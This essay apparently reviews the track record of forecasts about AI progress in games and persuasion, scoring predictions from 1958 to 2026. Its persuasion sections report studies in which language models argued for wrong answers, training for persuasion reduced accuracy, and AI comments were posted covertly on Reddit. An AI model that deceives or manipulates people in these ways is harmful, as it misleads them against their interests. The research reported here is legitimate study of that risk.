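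People had a larger role in a negotiation tournament that MIT researchers organised in 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for language models, which then bargained with each other in more than 100,000 negotiations. The results depended on the entrants' skill at writing instructions as well as the models' skill at bargaining, and again the models had no human opponents.

No dated forecasts seem to exist for any of these contests, so the results can't show that anyone misjudged the pace of progress.

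One open question on a prediction site, *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, would fill part of the gap by testing whether such models do this in Diplomacy by 2028. The standard is much lower than the expert play in Kokotajlo's forecast, since any score above an equal share of 14.3% beats the average of the other six players. But the model must be general-purpose, which Cicero was not, so it would be closer to the kind of program Kokotajlo had in mind.

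## Forecasts of persuasion outside games, 2013 to 2026

Cicero won most of its Diplomacy games while persuading people about half as often as other people did. Because a player can win without being especially persuasive, forecasts about persuasion need a separate record. These forecasts are vaguer than those about chess. Few of the forecasters named a year, and together they used "persuasion" to mean at least three different achievements: matching an ordinary person in a short exchange, beating skilled persuaders, and changing how a whole society behaves.

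### Persuasion as a barrier to automation

The first forecasts came from research on which jobs computers would take over. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the risk of automation for 702 American occupations. They argued that computers could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, except handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence, such as "negotiation, persuasion and care". They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in these three kinds of work "over the next decade or two".

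Frey and Osborne's main evidence about social intelligence was that programs failed to pass as human even in text conversations. Since 1990, judges in an annual contest called the Loebner Prize had chatted with people and programs without knowing which was which, and the more sophisticated programs had not fooled them. Frey and Osborne thought the programs failed because they lacked the large store of common sense that people have but can't easily put into words.

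To turn this view into probabilities, they and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then took nine measures of each occupation from a US government database, including the levels of persuasion and negotiation it requires. An algorithm learned how these measures related to the 70 labels and calculated the probability that each occupation could be automated. If the researchers believed that persuasive jobs were safe, their labels would reflect that belief and so would the algorithm's probabilities, which are therefore not independent evidence that persuasion is hard for computers.

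Others made similar forecasts. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that the MIT economist David Autor had told a 2014 conference that some jobs would probably resist automation for the next few decades because their routine tasks were hard to separate from interpersonal ones. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) drew on Frey and Osborne, and predicted that people who negotiate or persuade were unlikely to be replaced "with any haste". It reasoned that text was the simplest form of social interaction and machines had not mastered even that, so body language would take them much longer.

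The premise about text stopped being true within twelve years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

However, Frey and Osborne expected persuasive work to be safe from automation only if it required a high level of social skill, which they thought computers lacked. They put telemarketers among the occupations most at risk, although telemarketing consists mostly of trying to persuade people.

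In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated AI. They now conceded that if people could do a task remotely, AI could potentially do it too, and they mentioned that Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear.

Frey and Osborne still thought that work done in person, or built on long relationships, would stay with people. Amazon, for example, assigned human account managers to large brands such as Nestlé and used AI for contracts too small to be worth a person's time. Doctors differ in how well they get patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne thought that trust built in person probably helps. This claim is narrower than their 2013 one and is partly about what customers and patients will accept, so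 companies could still choose human account managers even if a program argued better.

### McKinsey's dates

In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated the year when technology would perform as well as the median person in each of a range of abilities used at work, and in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it revised the estimates. The table uses the approximate dates in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*. The last two columns show how the 2017 estimates would score if the 2023 ones proved exactly right.

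| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Signed error, if 2023 is right | Wait ratio, if 2023 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing emotions and social cues | 2037 | 2030 | −7 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning about them | 2050 | 2033 | −17 | 0.48 |
| Responding to them | 2048 | 2031 | −17 | 0.45 |
| Coordinating with several others | 2045 | 2035 | −10 | 0.64 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | −20 | 0.23 |
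| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | −25 | 0.19 |
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | −30 | 0.21 |

McKinsey moved all of these dates earlier, but moved those for social abilities the least. In 2017 it had expected AI to take longer to understand language than to acquire any of the social abilities. By 2023 it expected AI to understand language within about two years, but to need seven to ten years to handle emotions as well as a typical person.

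These abilities do not include persuasion. McKinsey seems to have assumed that a machine has to read people before it can deal with them well, much as chess experts assumed that a program needed a master's judgement. But a program that argues by text may be able to change someone's mind without noticing how the person feels.

McKinsey's later work kept the same assumption. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours. They estimated that about a fifth of all hours went to desk work that drew on social and emotional skills still mostly beyond AI, such as a teacher reading a student's expression or a salesperson sensing that a client is losing interest. They expected negotiation and coaching to be among the skills that automation changes least by 2030.

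That forecast can't be checked until 2030, and it concerns how work will change. If AI negotiates well by then but companies still send people to negotiate, the forecast will have been right.

### Propaganda and superhuman persuasion

People who worked on AI worried more that persuasion would come early. In the 2021 story that included his Diplomacy forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo described AI propaganda spreading through 2024 and beyond. Companies already trained models to get people to click on an advertisement and buy something. In the story, developers also train models to produce content that, according to random polling, "pushes people towards opinion X, on average". The method is first used on a large scale in 2022, to reduce vaccine hesitancy, and political campaigns use it heavily before the 2024 American election. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, China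 and other countries pursue it with "more gusto". By 2026 the internet has split, with liberals and conservatives using separate sets of technology.

When Collier asked about this in 2026, Kokotajlo said, "I basically missed this". He thought AI propaganda had happened, though not on the scale he had feared. He used to explain the error by saying that governments, companies and campaigns had been slow to adopt the technology, but he was no longer sure. He also suggested that he had extrapolated from technology companies' politics in 2021, when many seemed to be using moderation to influence public debate, and that this had since gone out of fashion.

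Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in October 2023. He wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that the results might be very strange. The post appears in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*.

Altman's forecast gives an order of events but no date. It would be right if AI became a superhuman persuader well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and wrong if general intelligence came first. He did not define either term. The forecast may already have come true if "superhuman" means better than most people, but nobody has proposed a clear test for whether AI is better than any person who has ever lived.

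By October 2025 Altman's concern had shifted to accidental AI persuasion, which worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the notes to Cowen's (2025) interview with him, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Accidental persuasion requires no superhuman skill, since a modest influence on each person would be enough if the same few models talked to a large share of the population.

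### How developers classified the risk

AI companies had to decide whether to include persuasion among the dangers they tested for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Its scale for persuasion came close to separating the different meanings of the word. A model at the "medium" level was roughly as persuasive in writing as typical human authors. At "high" it matched a country's most effective politicians or activists, and at "critical" it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

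In August 2024, OpenAI placed GPT-4o just inside the medium level for written persuasion. Overall, its writing was no more persuasive than the human texts OpenAI compared it with, though it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The term refers to the risk that people could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm.

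These decisions don't clearly show whether a company expected persuasion to become dangerous, though they are sometimes read that way. A company can drop a category because it thinks the risk is small, because it can't measure the risk, or because it thinks rules for users work better than tests before release. DeepMind also chose a narrower term. Dawn Bloxwich, who directs responsible development at DeepMind, said in remarks reproduced by the University of Birmingham that the same ability could help people to eat better or drop bad habits. Persuasion and manipulation may need the same skill, and a test of skill alone can't tell them apart.

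### Against ordinary people

By around the time ChatGPT appeared, AI could write arguments about as persuasive as those of ordinary people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants on policies such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons. Arguments written by language models changed readers' attitudes about as much as arguments written by members of the public.

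Debates are a harder test, because the program has to respond to what the other side says. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people to short online debates against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

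With the personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had none. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If the two opponents were equally persuasive, the odds that GPT-4 did better would be 1 to 1, so the result converts like this:

chance that GPT-4 was the more persuasive = 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64%

This leaves out pairs in which the two did equally well. The margin of error runs from 56% to 72%, so the experiment shows fairly clearly that GPT-4 had an advantage but not how large it was. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not significantly better than people.

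*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) then combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations, which means that about 50.6% of the time, a randomly chosen person who heard from an AI would have been more persuaded than one who heard from a human. Results varied a lot between studies, depending on the model, the topic, and whether participants read one message or had a conversation. The average supports the claim that AI had caught up with ordinary people, but it doesn't show how persuasive the best model could be in the most favourable format.

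### Against paid and expert persuaders

Most people in these experiments had little reason to try hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered participants money for doing well. More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz, and some of them answered questions while chatting with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had instructions to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded, and quiz takers earned one for correct answers, so being misled cost them money.

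Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders' suggestions. Claude did better whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with a financial motive, not experts in persuasion. Quiz questions also suit a language model because it can produce a plausible explanation for almost any answer in seconds. And few people have strong feelings about the answers.

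*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) tested messages from GPT-4 against those of professional persuaders in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues. This is the best evidence here for the claim about skilled persuaders, but it covers only single written messages. The experts could not ask questions, adapt to the reader or build trust, which good negotiators and fundraisers rely on.

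All these experiments used models that were old by late 2026, so the results are better read as a minimum for what AI can do than as an estimate of it.

### What makes a model persuasive

In the largest study of the period, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They tested how the models' persuasiveness depended on model size, instructions, tailoring to the individual, and extra training aimed at persuasion.

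One form of extra training resembled the training in Kokotajlo's story. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's views, then used it to choose among several replies at each turn. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the best instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. This finding is hard to reconcile with the debate experiment, in which GPT-4 had a clear advantage only when given personal details, but it deserves more weight because it comes from a far larger sample.

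The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A large supply of relevant claims, some of them false, was enough for AI to change people's opinions by text. It did this without reading faces or understanding the other person's emotions, abilities that the forecasts of 2013 to 2017 had treated as the main obstacle.

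### Do laboratory effects carry over?

Participants in experiments get paid to pay attention. Voters can close the window, and most never open it. Suppose that a conversation moves opinions by four points, that one voter in twenty has such a conversation, and that 40% of the effect is left after a month:

average shift across all voters = 4 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.08 points

The one in twenty is invented, but the other two figures are realistic. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues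 measured how long such effects last, between 36% and 42% remained after a month.

The American presidential result is much smaller than the 16 points for British political issues, probably because people had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than about most policies. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of around ten points among opposition voters. Collier also told Kokotajlo that people are hard to move on their core political beliefs. An experiment in which one chatbot argues for one side leaves out the replies that the other side would make in a real campaign, often with the same tools.

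The best reply to the sceptics is to compare AI with what campaigns already do, since advertisements and canvassers face the same indifferent public. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris effect was about four times as large as the effects earlier researchers had measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for the cost of reaching people. In their two experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots were only about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily.

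Some effects also last longer than a month. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later.

A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though the study that produced it should not have been run without its subjects' consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments for several months in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Their draft paper, which became public in April 2025, reported that the comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as the human baseline. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented. The setting was more realistic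 than an experiment that pays people to pay attention, but people who ask to have their minds changed are not typical.

The calculation of 0.08 points also assumes that a campaign has to bring voters to its chatbot. Kokotajlo told Collier that billions of people were already talking to chatbots. If an assistant that everyone used had the same effect, it would reach close to 100% of voters and the shift would be twenty times as large. He thought a company that wanted to do this would tilt its model only very slightly, which outsiders would struggle to detect by examining its answers. Outsiders would have to measure the effect on users instead.

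Kokotajlo didn't believe that companies were doing it. No employee had reported it, and a company would first have to solve the difficult problem of measuring whether each user's views had changed. Collier added that developers who had tried to give models a political slant, as with Elon Musk's Grok, had found it harder than expected.

The sceptics have the better case about elections so far, because nobody has shown that AI changed a national result. Their case is weaker for influence that builds up slowly through assistants people consult every day, since the experiments have mostly measured single conversations. Kokotajlo, who called his error bars "huge", thought AI propaganda might already be as large as he had predicted, but also that its effect might be negligible. The people who run networks of fake accounts would know more, but they don't publish their results.

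### Too late, too early or still open

| Forecast | Made | Meaning of persuasion | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: unlikely for "a decade or two" | 2013 | matching an ordinary person by text | reached by 2023: signed error 0 to −10, wait ratio 1.0 to 0.5 |
| The same | 2013 | replacing people in highly social jobs | not due until 2033 on the longer reading |
| Autor: not for "the next few decades" | 2014 | replacing people in jobs with interpersonal tasks | not yet due |
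| McKinsey: social and emotional abilities in 2037 to 2050 | 2017 | none directly | not yet due; 7 to 17 years too late by McKinsey's own revision |
| Kokotajlo: campaigns train AI on measured opinion change | 2021 | changing a society by 2024 | probably too early: signed error at least +2 if not reached |
| Altman: superhuman persuasion before general intelligence | 2023 | beating skilled persuaders, or more | open |
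| Yee and colleagues: negotiation among the skills that change least by 2030 | 2025 | use of the skill at work | not yet due |

The first row depends on a generous reading, because Frey and Osborne were writing about jobs, and a program that can win a short argument can't necessarily do the work of a public relations specialist. But they based their forecast on the failure of programs in text conversation, which ended near the beginning of the period they named.

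Kokotajlo predicted both a technology and its consequences. He was at most slightly early about the technology, since researchers had shown by 2025 that a model could be trained on measured changes of opinion. He was further off about how many campaigns and governments would use such methods and how much difference it would make. The evaluation of his story likewise found that, among his other predictions, the technical ones were generally more accurate than those about society.

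## Were hidden information and persuasion misjudged more than other skills?

As far as the record shows, forecasters probably did not misjudge hidden information and persuasion more than other skills. They missed by similar factors when predicting chess and Go, games of hidden information, and persuasion. But only eight dated forecasts cover the last two groups, and a few disputed verdicts are enough to change the comparison. Forecasts that the same people made about several games at once give a fairer test. They contain a repeated error about bridge but not about Scrabble, although both are games of hidden information.

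### The combined record

The table lists the main dated forecasts from the earlier sections, except forecasts of "never", forecasts not yet due, and trends calculated in hindsight. It also omits the 2016 survey, which allows a separate comparison, and the individual answers to the 1989 Edmonton survey, which its median already covers. Where people dispute an outcome, the table uses the reading closest to the forecaster's words.

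| Forecast | Made | Wording | Outcome | Signed error | Wait ratio | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | chess champion within ten years | 1997 | +29 | 3.9 | perfect information |
| McCarthy | 1968 | program beats Levy at chess within ten years | 1989 | +11 | 2.1 | perfect information |
| Papert | 1969 | the same within five years | 1989 | +15 | 4.0 | perfect information |
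| Thompson | about 1980 | chess champion beaten in 2011 | 1997 | −14 | 0.55 | perfect information |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | the same in 1994 | 1997 | +3 | 1.4 | perfect information |
| Berliner | by 1989 | the same in 1993 | 1997 | +4 | 2.0 | perfect information |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | the same in about 2000 | 1997 | −3 | 0.73 | perfect information |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | the same in 1998 | 1997 | −1 | 0.88 | perfect information |
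| Marsland | 1991 | the same in 2016 | 1997 | −19 | 0.24 | perfect information |
| Hyatt | 1993 | the same in 2010–2020 | 1997 | −18 | 0.18 | perfect information |
| Levy | about 1994 | champion-level Go in about 2035 | 2016 | −19 | 0.54 | perfect information |
| Hut | 1997 | the same in a hundred years | 2016 | −81 | 0.19 | perfect information |
| Schaeffer and Müller | 2001 | the same after "many decades" | 2016 | −15 or worse | 0.5 or less | perfect information |
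| Shogi forecast | 2001 | champion program in a few decades | 2017 | −14 | 0.53 | perfect information |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | champion-level Go within ten years | 2016 | −1 | 0.9 | perfect information |
| Yamashita | 2011 | superhuman Go in four years | 2016 | +1 | 1.25 | perfect information |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go professional beaten in "maybe ten years" | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 | perfect information |
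| Bostrom | 2014 | Go champion beaten in about a decade | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 | perfect information |
| Martel | 1997 | GIB the best bridge player in about 2003 | not by 2026 | at least +23 | at least 4.8 | hidden information |
| Brundage | January 2017 | even chance of beating a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | 2018 | 0 | 1.0 | hidden information |
| Churchill | August 2017 | program beats a human at StarCraft in five years | 2018 | −4 | 0.27 | hidden information |
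| Korzekwa's acquaintances, median | 2019 | best at StarCraft with human limits in two years | not publicly by 2026 | at least +5 | at least 3.5 | hidden information |
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | persuasion safe for "a decade or two" | 2023, for short texts | −5 (midpoint) | 0.67 | persuasion |
| Brown, as recalled | 2019 | success at Diplomacy in a decade | 2022 | −7 | 0.3 | persuasion |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 | 2022 | −3 | 0.25 | persuasion |
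| Kokotajlo | 2021 | campaigns rely on persuasion-trained AI by 2024 | probably not by 2026 | at least +2 | at least 1.7 | persuasion |

Forecasts about perfect-information games missed by 15 years on average, compared with about 8 for hidden information and 4 for persuasion. But many of the perfect-information forecasts had much longer horizons, so the wait ratio is the better measure.

To compare the size of the errors regardless of direction, turn every wait ratio below 1 upside down and leave the others as they are. The geometric mean of the resulting error factors gives a typical value for each group:

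hidden information = (4.8 × 1.0 × 3.7 × 3.5)^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

persuasion = (1.5 × 3.3 × 4.0 × 1.7)^(1/4) ≈ 2.4

The same calculation for the 18 forecasts about perfect-information games also gives 2.4.

| Skill | Forecasts | Typical error factor | Median error factor | Geometric mean of wait ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 18 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| Hidden information | 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
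| Persuasion | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.54 |

As the last column shows, milestones in perfect-information games and in persuasion tended to arrive sooner than forecasters expected, while milestones in hidden-information games tended to arrive later. Forecasts for hidden-information games look worse by their median error than by their typical factor, but the median of four numbers depends only on the middle two.

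Error factors vary far more within the groups than between them, ranging from 1.1 to 5.6 among the 18 perfect-information forecasts. Four forecasts picked at random from those 18 would usually have a typical factor between 1.4 and 4, so neither 2.8 nor 2.4 is evidence of a real difference.

### How much depends on a few verdicts

The 26 forecasts are not independent, because eight concern a single event, Kasparov's defeat, and seven concern AlphaGo's victory. If Kasparov had played the sixth game of the 1997 match better, all eight chess scores would have changed. The hidden-information group covers only bridge and StarCraft. No dated forecast about Stratego seems to survive, and the only one about poker comes from the 2016 survey. The persuasion group has two forecasts about Diplomacy, one recalled after the fact, and two about the world outside games.

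Disputed milestones change the results most for small groups of forecasts. Churchill spoke of beating "a human" at StarCraft. If that means the best human, the milestone has not been reached, and the typical error factor for hidden information falls from 2.8 to 2.4, the same as for perfect information.

The effect on persuasion is larger. No program has publicly beaten top Diplomacy players in games with long negotiations. If expert-level play requires that, Kokotajlo's forecast was slightly too early instead of too late, and Brown's is not due until 2029. The typical error factor for the three remaining forecasts would be 1.5, making persuasion the best-predicted skill. The mean wait ratio would rise from 0.54 to 1.1, so forecasters would no longer appear to expect persuasion too late.

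Changing the chess milestone from Kasparov's defeat in 1997 to Kramnik's in 2006 matters less. The error factor for perfect information stays at 2.4, because the optimistic forecasts become less accurate and the pessimistic ones more accurate by about the same amount. But the mean wait ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.96, which is almost exactly on time.

### The same people, several games

Comparing Hut's forecast for Go with Martel's for bridge partly compares the forecasters themselves, since one expert may be cautious by temperament and another may have a program to promote. A fairer test compares forecasts that the same people made about different games at the same time.

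The best example is *Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991), from the proceedings of a 1990 computer games tournament. It forecast how well programs would play 15 games in 2000, placing each game at one of five levels: solved, above the world champion, equal to the champion, grandmaster or amateur. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) reprinted the list with comments. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) made a similar list for 2010.

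Tsan-sheng Hsu (not the Hsu who built Deep Blue) reproduces the second list in his lecture notes, *Games solved* (2013). His version has no column lines, so only the levels of awari, chess, bridge and Go, in the top row, are clear. The order of the entries implies the levels of the other games. Scheuring confirms in *Solved Games (I)* (2010) that the forecasters expected checkers to be solved and Scrabble to be played almost perfectly.

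| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Result | Forecast for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awari, an African board game | solved | wrong by two years | solved | right |
| Checkers | above champion | right | solved | right (2007) |
| Othello | above champion | right | solved | wrong (2023) |
| Chess | equal to champion | right | above champion | right |
| Go | amateur | right | amateur | right |
| Backgammon | above champion | slightly too high | above champion | probably right |
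| Draughts on a 10-by-10 board | equal to champion | unclear | above champion | unclear |
| Chinese chess | grandmaster | unclear | equal to champion | unclear |
| Scrabble | above champion | right | above champion | right |
| Bridge | grandmaster | too high | grandmaster | not shown |

The 1990 list also named four simpler games that programs had solved by 2000. Two of these were hardly forecasts, because programs had already solved connect-four and qubic, a three-dimensional form of noughts and crosses. The forecasters knew only that connect-four had been solved. The other two, nine men's morris and go-moku, count as correct forecasts.

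Leaving out the unclear cases, the forecasters were right about 11 of 14 placements for games without hidden information (six of eight for 2000 and five of six for 2010). For games with hidden information, they were right about two of four, getting Scrabble right both times and bridge wrong both times. Backgammon belongs in the first group because both players can see the dice. Allis classifies it with the imperfect-information games, but moving it there would change these results little.

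This result depends on the meaning of "grandmaster". According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, the word meant only that a program could beat most human players. GIB may well have been that good by 2000. By this definition, the forecasters could have been right about where they placed all four games with hidden information, including bridge.

In 1994 Allis called the bridge forecast "somewhat optimistic" and wrote that he would have chosen "master" if the scale had included it. The best programs at the time were amateurs at most. The 2002 list still gave bridge the same level, with ten more years to reach it.

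Scrabble was much easier for computers. A player can't see the opponent's letters, but a program can store the complete official dictionaries and search them faster than any person. Once the bag is empty, it can also work out which letters the opponent holds. In 1998 the program Maven beat a leading North American player nine games to five. Bridge has no equivalent of the dictionary, and its players must exchange information with a partner. Neither list included poker, so the test covers only these two hidden-information games.

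Both lists put bridge one level above Go. Each Go forecast was right for its own date, but the ranking was a poor guide to whether programs would master bridge or Go first. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six years after the second list's target date, while programs have still not publicly beaten the best bridge players at the complete game.

David Levy had made the same comparison earlier. In his November 1984 article, Levy predicted what programs would be able to do by 1994:

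| Forecast for 1994 | Result |
|---|---|
| A program beats a chess grandmaster in a tournament game | right, in 1988 |
| A program plays bridge as well as a strong club player | wrong |
| No program plays Go above beginner level | roughly right |
| Fewer than 1% of computer owners can beat the best home program at their favourite game | no clear test |

Even the Go result is debatable, because Allis rated the best programs of 1994 as weak club players.

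The contrast was sharper in 1989. In the Edmonton survey, Levy expected a program to beat the chess champion in 2014. According to Allis, Levy also predicted that year that existing technology was enough to create a world-champion bridge program by brute-force search. He was 17 years too pessimistic about chess, and his bridge prediction is still unfulfilled after 37 years. Schaeffer made a milder version of the same error in 2001, when he was hopeful about bridge but expected champion-level Go to take many decades.

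All these people expected too much of bridge programs, but forecasters didn't make the same mistake about every game with hidden information. These people were right about Scrabble, and others were too pessimistic about poker. In the 2016 survey, where the same group of researchers made all the forecasts, the average Brier score under Levermore's scoring was 0.13 for the two game tasks with hidden information (poker and StarCraft) and 0.11 for the other five.

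There is almost no test of this kind for persuasion. Herbert Simon came close in 1960, in a passage quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He predicted that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, but that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in a few kinds of work, including services that depend on face-to-face contact. The first prediction failed, and the second can't be tested separately because people still had the advantage in most other work in 1980 too.

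### The decade of the forecast

The date of a forecast predicts the direction of its error better than the type of skill does.

| Forecast made | Number | Geometric mean of wait ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1969 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 1980–1997 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 2001–2021 | 13 | 0.59 |

Early forecasters expected milestones much too soon, and later ones more often expected them too late. This fits Muehlhauser's reading of AI history. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which researchers had learned from their failed early predictions and few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In chess, for example, Levy said that years of premature forecasts had "conditioned" him.

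However, the three early forecasts are not a fair sample of their period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported by Muehlhauser, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The optimism of Simon, McCarthy and Papert may have been typical of the field's founders but not of its researchers.

The date also matters when comparing skills, because all eight forecasts about hidden information and persuasion date from 1997 or later. The seven forecasts about perfect-information games from the same years have a typical error factor of 2.5 and a mean wait ratio of 0.42. The ratio for persuasion is 0.54, so AI progress there surprised people slightly less than it did in Go and shogi. The forecasts about hidden information still differ from the others because of Martel's forecast for bridge and the one by Korzekwa's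 acquaintances for StarCraft.

### Measured trends

Four of the forecasts in the combined table extended a measured rate of improvement in ratings, ranks or computing speed: Levy's line, Feng-hsiung Hsu's calculation, Yamashita's extrapolation and Bostrom's estimate. Their typical error factor is 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the other 22. Without Bostrom, who had the rate about right but misjudged how much improvement was still needed, the factor would be 1.2.

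The hidden-information forecasts may have done slightly worse because progress was harder to track. Chess and Go had rating systems, and programs regularly played people. Bridge had less of both, since its computer championships admitted only programs and a reliable comparison between top players takes hundreds of deals. Brundage had no trend to extrapolate for StarCraft.

Poker is the best evidence that the forecasters' problem was the lack of a trend rather than the hidden cards. Once researchers could measure how large a poker game their methods could solve, extending that trend would have given a forecast for the two-player limit game that was off by only a year and a half. But this calculation was made in hindsight, when it is easy to pick a trend that worked.

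Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to expect this pattern. They draw on psychological research showing that experts judge better when they get prompt feedback, can break a problem into parts, and have objective methods of analysis. Chess programmers had all three after about 1970. Levy saw the programs improve from one tournament to the next and could compare their ratings with his own.

The four forecasts about persuasion were no worse than those about chess, even though, on the same criteria, persuasion should have been unusually hard to predict. Before language models, researchers had few results to learn from and no common scale for comparing a program with a person. The theory may matter less here than it seems to, but it is more likely that four cases are too few to reveal the difference.

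### Effort and changes of method

Chinese chess shows how much effort can matter. It is a perfect-information game of similar size to Western chess, and programmers used similar methods for both. Allis thought Chinese chess programs lagged mainly because fewer people worked on them. A decade after Deep Blue, the best had reached the level of a 7-dan professional, according to Tsan-sheng Hsu, and were still improving. The two games differ in other ways, but hidden information can't explain the delay because neither game has any.

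Awari is an even clearer case. In 1994 Allis calculated that two terabytes of disk space would be enough to solve it by listing every position. He expected the work to take several years only because nobody considered it a priority. Researchers solved it in 2002, two years after the date on the first list.

The amount of effort laboratories put into the other games could have made some forecasts too early and others too late. Google's resources brought champion-level Go sooner than small teams would have, and DeepMind left StarCraft with the strictest version of that milestone unmet. Bridge may not yet have had a comparable project. If so, Martel and Levy misjudged how interested laboratories would be, and their errors are little evidence of how difficult the game is.

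However, Allis pointed out that Go programs remained weak in 1994 despite large prizes and programmers who were strong players. He thought bridge and Go programs were both held back because they couldn't learn from experience as people do. He expected people to stay ahead in both games for at least another decade.

He was right about the decade and, for Go, about the obstacle. Part of the solution already existed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program he described, had reached world-class strength by playing 1.5 million games against itself. AlphaGo later relied on self-play too, but nobody has yet applied such methods to all of bridge with the same success.

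Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes "grind", a large amount of a known kind of work, from progress that needs a new insight. They argue that people can estimate grind fairly well but can hardly estimate insight at all. Chess after 1980 was mostly grind, and the better forecasts were off by three or four years. Go needed new methods in 2006 and again in 2015, poker needed one in 2007, and Diplomacy needed a way to connect a language model to a planner. New methods surprised forecasters in games with and without hidden information, so the need for new insights fits the record of errors better than the type of skill does.

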